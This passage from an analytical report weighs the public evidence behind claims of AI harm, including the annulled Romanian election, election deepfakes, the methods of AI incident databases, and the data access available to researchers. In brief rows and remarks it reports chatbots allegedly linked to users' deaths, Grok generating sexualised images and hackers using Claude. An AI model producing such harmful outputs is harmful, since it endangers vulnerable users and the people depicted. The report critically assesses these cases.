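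The effect on the vote is the hardest claim to judge. Georgescu polled 6.2% in mid-November and 10.6% on 20 and 21 November, then won 22.94% of the vote on election day. This rise fits the surge on TikTok. The service also says TikTok failed to label his videos as political and filtered his rivals' posts much more heavily. But a candidate who is becoming popular also attracts more posts, and the polls may have missed many of his voters.

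He finished about 3.8 percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate, so he would have missed the run-off if he had lost more than about a sixth of his votes. The unlawful parts of the campaign could have won him that many votes. But many of the people who promoted him were real supporters entitled to do so. The votes they won for him don't count as manipulation, and nobody has separated them from any votes won by unlawful campaigning.

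| Claim about Romania | Public evidence | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts acted together | Strong, though the share that were fake is unknown | TikTok's login and device records, shared with independent researchers |
| Somebody made undeclared payments | Strong for the payments, weak for Georgescu's knowledge of them | Messages or contracts between the payer and the campaign |
| Russia directed the campaign | Weak | Instructions or money traced to a Russian agency |
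| AI produced the content | Very weak | Tests on the original videos and comments |
| The campaign changed the result | Plausible but unmeasured | A survey that followed the same voters, matched with what they saw on TikTok |

### The trials and the European case

Georgescu's later prosecutions do little to fill these gaps. In August 2026 the High Court allowed him, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others to be tried for actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). Prosecutors allege a plan for violence after the annulment, so even a conviction would not show that anyone had manipulated the vote beforehand. In a separate trial, Georgescu is accused of spreading propaganda for Romania's interwar fascist movement. He attended a hearing in that case on 3 November (Ciobanu, 2026, *Călin Georgescu,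 în boxa acuzaților în procesul de propagandă legionară*).

In the third case, prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial on 12 November over a supposed bank guarantee for which a businessman paid €1.1 million, according to Veridica's *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*. He had been in custody since 29 September. None of the three cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

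The European Commission's case against TikTok is more relevant. BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) notes that the Commission opened it in December 2024 to examine whether the company had properly managed risks to elections under the Digital Services Act. The Commission could obtain the internal records that outsiders lack, but almost two years later it does not appear to have published a decision on the Romanian election.

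### How much proof a court needs

In its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, set out when a court may cancel an election. The court must clearly establish significant irregularities, and these must be serious enough that they may have affected the outcome. A court that acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, has to explain what evidence convinced it.

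The experts thought that requiring proof of an actual effect would set "too high a hurdle". A court can compare 500 lost ballots with the margin of victory, but nobody can count the votes that an undeclared payment to an influencer produced. If courts insisted on such a count, candidates could break campaign finance rules with little fear of having the result annulled.

Courts also have a practical reason to act early, because investigating accounts, payments and foreign links can take years, as the European Commission's TikTok case shows. By then the winner may have served much of a term, and some countries do not allow a court to cancel the result once the winner has taken office. The Venice Commission accepts that a court may consider the uncertainty created by a possible foreign attack.

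But annulment also does harm, because it discards the votes of millions of people who did nothing wrong. The experts say it should be a last resort, used only when it does less damage than letting the result stand. They also say a court must identify the violations and evidence precisely and must not rely only on classified intelligence. A candidate's success on social media is not a violation in itself, and they find it hard to see how a campaign's messages alone could justify annulment.

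APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission*, a statement by a Romanian human rights group, presents the report as a finding that the annulment violated democratic standards. The experts expressly declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case, so that conclusion is the group's own. The criticism is still reasonable, because the papers the government declassified before the court ruled mostly contain the agencies' conclusions without the data behind them, and outsiders still cannot check much of the evidence. By the experts' standard, the undeclared payments were a better ground for annulment than Russian direction or AI, because a platform had confirmed them and campaign finance law covers them.

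### Counts of AI content in elections

Single cases can't show how much AI content voters saw in other elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined examples from around the world that *WIRED* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some campaigns had used AI openly, for instance to translate a speech. For the deceptive items, they estimated that people could have made similar material without AI at modest cost.

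Their count includes only items that journalists noticed, so it would miss a voice message that circulated only in private chats. It also does not measure how many people saw the items or whether anyone changed their vote. Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 27 viral pieces of AI content in the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no evidence that they affected the results.

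Experiments can measure an effect directly. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, and few people give a stranger's post that much attention. The scale also measured support for a candidate rather than actual votes.

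## Standards for judging a claim of AI harm

The studies of election deepfakes cover one kind of AI content. For AI harm as a whole, journalists and policymakers often cite one of two incident databases. Both depend heavily on press reports, and neither verifies every report.

### How the databases collect entries

People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which qualify. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

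Atherton and McGregor write that the database records public allegations and does not rule on them. Editors therefore put words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" in the titles. They can drop these words once a court or regulator has found a violation, but not after a settlement in which nobody admitted wrongdoing.

Each entry in the database covers one event, however many articles describe it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives 6,173 as the number of reports in May, when the database had about 1,470 entries. Counting reports as incidents would therefore overstate the number of incidents about fourfold.

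The other database belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the events related to AI into incidents, hazards and news that is neither. Another model then uses three of the articles to write a title and summary and label the type of harm. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

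The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The totals have grown quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, compared with 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. TechRound reports 346 for 2025 from the same database, 179 of them (52%) involving deepfakes. The two totals for 2025 probably differ because editors keep adding events from past years. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

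The number of entries equals the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that the database records. Suppose 1,000 events happen in one year and the database records 10% of them, which makes 100 entries. The next year, 1,200 events happen and it records 13%, which makes 156 entries. Entries have risen by 56%, close to the actual increase in entries for 2025, although harmful events have risen by only 20%. If the database had recorded 16% of events in the second year, 156 entries would mean 975 events, fewer than the year before.

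Nobody knows the real share, but it has probably changed. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny. The editors' choices also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and the next roundup (Atherton, 2026) covers 108 for the following three months. The number reached 148 for May to July 2026.

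Entries about political influence rose from 16 in Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 to 25 in the one for May to July. Fourteen of those 25 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, and without them the category would have shrunk to 11. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. His search made the database more complete, but he warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurred.

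The amount of harm also varies from entry to entry. One from the same batch concerns a woman in Ontario who reportedly lost $14,000 in a cryptocurrency scam, and another concerns an automated system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake. The data center dispute takes up three entries: the campaigns that OpenAI found, the Russian fabrication about Armenia and the Facebook pages run from Bangladesh.

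The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate entry. The software tries to merge similar events, but a story that ran for weeks, as the one about Grok's images did, could still be counted several times. The monitor's count peaked in January 2026, the month of that story, but nobody has shown how much Grok contributed to the peak. The OECD's methodology also gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards, about 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another.

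Press attention also affects counts of incidents by category. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious use rose eightfold after 2022, while those involving AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Journalists may have found discrimination less newsworthy that year. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares each theme's share of coverage, which removes the effect of growth in the total but still measures what the press covers. MIT researchers, who use a language model to sort incident reports, recommend treating any trends as indicative and checking them by other means.

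Unlike these databases, a survey can estimate what share of organisations have had AI incidents. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among the affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations but not more widespread. The survey left out China, and managers may not know about every incident or want to admit to it.

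### How an allegation became a recorded harm

The OECD monitor's entry on a bot farm reported by X shows that automated labels can present possible harm as actual harm. The company had said that 200 Chinese accounts "could manipulate" the debate about data centers. The model that labelled the event classed the harm as "realized, not just potential", on the grounds that the accounts were posting and influencing narratives. It listed harm to communities, although X had published no figures for how many people saw the posts.

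By the OECD's own definitions, the evidence supported classifying the event as a hazard at most. The monitor normally writes an entry's summary when it adds the event, so a later check would not automatically correct the summary. The AI Incident Database worded its title for OpenAI's earlier findings more carefully, writing that accounts linked to China "reportedly" used ChatGPT in covert campaigns "targeting" American debates, and making no claim about the campaigns' effect.

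Both databases are useful for finding cases, comparing descriptions of them and seeing which kinds of harm recur. But they can't be used to measure how much harm AI has done. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn against treating the AI Incident Database as a census, and add that a lack of entries doesn't mean that no harm occurred.

### The nine cases against the five questions

The table rates the most widely repeated claim in each case. The elections case has two rows because the evidence from New Hampshire is much stronger than the evidence from Romania.

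"Shown" means public evidence or an admission supports a clear answer. "Partly shown" means the evidence answers only part of the question or comes mainly from one party. "Disputed" means both sides have a serious argument. "Not shown" means there is no good public evidence for the claim, and the table notes where evidence points against it.

| Claim | Did it happen? | Was AI used? | Who did it? | How many people did it reach? | What difference did it make? |
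|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok made millions of sexualised images | Shown | Shown | Disputed | Not shown | Partly shown |
| AI fraud cost Americans $893 million in 2025 | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not shown |
| Hackers used Claude to break into organisations | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not shown |
| Chatbots caused users' deaths | Shown | Shown | Disputed | Not shown | Disputed |
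| Chinese bots turned Americans against data centers | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown, and tiny | Not shown; evidence against |
| Bots drove the backlash against Swift and Roan | Disputed | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Bot networks promoted Trump and Poilievre | Shown | Shown | Not shown | Partly shown, and small | Not shown |
| AI-written emails stopped a California clean air rule | Partly shown | Not shown | Partly shown | Shown | Not shown |
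| A fake Biden call kept New Hampshire voters at home | Shown | Shown | Shown | Partly shown | Not shown |
| A foreign AI campaign won a round of Romania's election | Shown | Not shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not shown |

Some of these ratings are debatable. For Grok and the chatbots, nobody doubts which company ran the system, but the companies and their accusers disagree about who was responsible for the result. The California emails are rated "shown" for reach only because they went directly to the agency.

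The evidence gets weaker from left to right across the table. Seven of the ten events clearly happened, and four clearly involved AI. Only the New Hampshire case has a full answer about who did it, and none has one about what difference the AI or the campaign made. A single event can be better documented than its row as a whole. For example, the evidence for Arup's loss in the deepfake video call is far better than the evidence for the FBI's total.

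### Where claims most often fail

Missing data is the most common problem. Neither X nor GUDEA named the accounts it had flagged.

People also treat volume, such as X's 200,000 accounts, as evidence of reach. Similarly, they infer sponsorship from automation, as when many Canadians suspected the Conservatives of running the Kirkland Lake bots.

Other claims, such as Chainalysis's figures for scammers who bought AI tools, lack a suitable comparison group. Some rest on the word of someone who benefits from them, such as the consultant who credited CiviClick with the result in California. Such a source can still be right, but a reader should look for someone else who has seen the evidence.

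### Ten standards

Each of these standards comes from a case in which somebody met it or failed to.

1. Make the claim precise. "Three million sexualised images" included pictures of people in swimwear.
2. Publish records that others can check. Siegel and colleagues printed their counts for each ransomware group, so anyone could see that the evidence did not support their 80%.
3. Prove that AI played the role claimed. An account that introduced itself to a senator as an OpenAI language model is good evidence. CiviClick's advertisements for its AI tools are not.
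4. Give a denominator. A list of ChatGPT users who died by suicide means little without the number of users and the usual suicide rate.
5. Use a comparison group. Covert accounts from different governments seemed to be working together until Pantè and colleagues compared them with ordinary users interested in the same topics.
6. Identify the country, operator and sponsor separately. OpenAI's evidence about Data Center Bandwagon pointed to a country and a type of operator, but not to a sponsor.
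7. Measure reach. When Twitter shared the posts of six foreign networks, researchers could see that 84% had received no likes.
8. Estimate what would have happened otherwise. The share of revealing images from Grok's account fell sharply after X restricted it, which is some of the best evidence of this kind in the nine cases.
9. Disclose interests. The ransomware paper did not mention that Safe Security had funded the collaboration.
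10. Have somebody independent repeat the work. CCDH, the *New York Times* and others counted Grok's images with different methods and got broadly similar results. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study of German political bots and got a figure five times as high.

Not every standard applies to every claim. A lawsuit about one death does not need a measure of reach, and a claim about an election cannot be tested by repeating the election. A claim that meets none of the standards may still be true, because the evidence may be secret or nobody may have looked for it. The standards help a reader decide how far to believe a claim on the current evidence and what further evidence to ask for.

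Some of these standards take only a few minutes to apply. Anyone can ask what a number counts, what it is a share of and whether its source is selling something. Asking those questions would have prevented the worst headlines about several of the claims in the table.

### Confidence levels and severity scales

Intelligence agencies already have a system for describing uncertain conclusions. American analysts use words such as "likely" to express probability. Under a 2015 directive on their standards, "likely" means a 55 to 80% chance. They separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based mainly on the quality of their sources and reasoning. An analyst could think it likely that a government paid for a campaign but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant.

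Stating the probability of a claim separately from the strength of the evidence would have helped in several of the nine cases. Romania's intelligence service wrote that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated the TikTok accounts, but "allegedly" conveys neither. However, if an agency keeps its sources secret, its confidence level is useful only to people who trust the agency. Outsiders cannot examine the evidence, so the confidence level meets none of the standards that depend on publication.

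The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) proposes a scale for how bad an event is, with definitions for hazards and serious hazards, where the harm is potential, and for incidents, serious incidents and disasters, where it is actual. But a death is severe whether or not a chatbot caused it, so a high severity rating should not be read as strong evidence that AI caused the harm. There was also no agreed standard for "serious" incidents in 2024, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

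The AI Incident Database's wording rules come closest to rating evidence. They distinguish an allegation from an admission or an official finding. On attribution, Atherton and McGregor write that an account's origin, language or choice of themes is not enough to establish state control. But the database's five conditions for an entry do not include reach, so an influence operation can qualify without a known audience.

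A report could use several of these scales at once. For X's bot farm, it might call the Chinese origin likely with moderate confidence, leave open who sponsored it, and classify the event as a hazard until there is evidence that real people read its posts.

### How much proof each action needs

One objection to strict standards is that people get hurt while investigators collect evidence. The Canadian privacy commissioner issued his decision on Grok five months after the images had spread. Reliable studies of whether chatbots raise the suicide rate could take years. If X had waited for an official decision or a reliable study before restricting Grok, users would have made many more images.

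It makes sense to require different levels of proof for different actions. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *B* the harm that acting would prevent if it is true, and *C* the harm that acting would cause if it is false. Acting does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If a public warning about a fake recording would prevent nine times as much harm as a mistaken warning would cause, it is worth issuing when the chance that the recording is fake is above 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. If wrongly annulling an election is four times as bad as letting a corrupted result stand, annulment is justified only when the chance that the result was corrupted is above 4 ÷ (1 + 4), or 80%. Nobody can measure these harms so exactly, and people will disagree about them, but it is fairly clear that annulling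 an election should require a higher probability than issuing a warning.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the public | Brief confusion, and less trust in later warnings | A credible sign that the material is fake |
| Remove a post or account | A real user loses their voice, at least until an appeal | For a fake nude, the word of the person it depicts; for an account, signs of deception and not just frequent posting |
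| Fine a person or company | Lost money and reputation | Who was responsible, and which rule they broke |
| Annul an election | Millions of people lose valid votes | Specific violations, serious enough that they may have changed the result |

New Hampshire officials could warn voters about the fake Biden call before they knew who had made it. The FCC had to trace the calls to Steve Kramer before it could fine him, but it did not have to show that any voter had stayed at home, because the offence was falsifying the caller ID. Lawmakers can often avoid the hardest question, whether the conduct had an effect, by prohibiting the conduct itself.

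Reversible actions need less proof. A platform can hide a suspicious post for a day while staff check it, and OpenAI could change how ChatGPT answers suicidal users without accepting that earlier answers had caused any deaths. Such steps protect people while investigators gather evidence. A temporary measure may become permanent if nobody reviews it, so it should have an end date or a right of appeal.

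Evidence strong enough to justify acting on a claim may still be too weak to justify believing it. Officials who warn about a recording with a 10% chance of being fake should say that it might be fake. Newspapers that report such recordings as fake will be wrong nine times out of ten.

### Who has the evidence

A second objection is that platforms hold much of the data that outsiders need. Linvill could not see how many people had viewed the posts from the 200 accounts on X, but X could. If critics must measure reach before anyone believes them, a company can protect itself by keeping the figures secret.

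One answer is to expect more evidence from whoever has the records. When a platform announces a threat but withholds such figures, readers have good reason to doubt that the threat mattered. Likewise, a platform's statement that few users saw a harmful post deserves little weight if the company could release the number and chooses not to. Privacy law may justify withholding names and messages, but it is a weaker excuse for withholding totals.

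Researchers had better access to social media data a few years ago. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024, a year after X ended free access for academics. She has a professional interest in the subject because she works for a British taskforce on data access, but neither change is in doubt.

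The European Union now has the most relevant rules, in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. They cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about 10% of its population. Van de Kerkhof (2025) describes three routes to the data:

- Authorities can request data from the platforms.
- Vetted researchers can request data that is not public.
- Researchers can obtain public data in real time.

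Researchers have been able to apply for non-public platform data since 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). Applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). National regulators decide who qualifies. Ireland's regulator expects applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

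The DSA's system for researcher access is still new. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting of regulators and platforms to support the first requests. X is further behind. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet the rules on transparency and researchers' access and gave it six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). That puts the deadline in January 2027.

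Platforms and researchers disagree about how specific a data request must be. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers fear that narrow requests will miss risks nobody has identified yet. Both concerns are reasonable. If X named its 200 accounts, a researcher could easily write a precise request for their views, but one looking for an unknown network cannot list its accounts in advance. Regulators could allow a broad search of anonymised data first, then a narrower request for whatever looks suspicious.

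In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large services under the EU's Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The listing might help researchers study how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but it is unclear how far a search engine's duties extend to private conversations. The EU's AI Act and a California law also require AI developers to report incidents to authorities, but only the most serious or safety-critical ones meet the threshold, according to Booth.

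European access would help much more with some of the nine cases than with others. Researchers could use it to study the TikTok accounts in Romania or the spread of Grok's images in Europe. The law concerns risks to the EU, so a study of American opinion about data centers might not qualify. Most journalists do not belong to a research institution, so they could not apply for the non-public data. The records that would show who agreed to the California emails belong to CiviClick, which is not a large platform, so prosecutors or a court would have to demand them.
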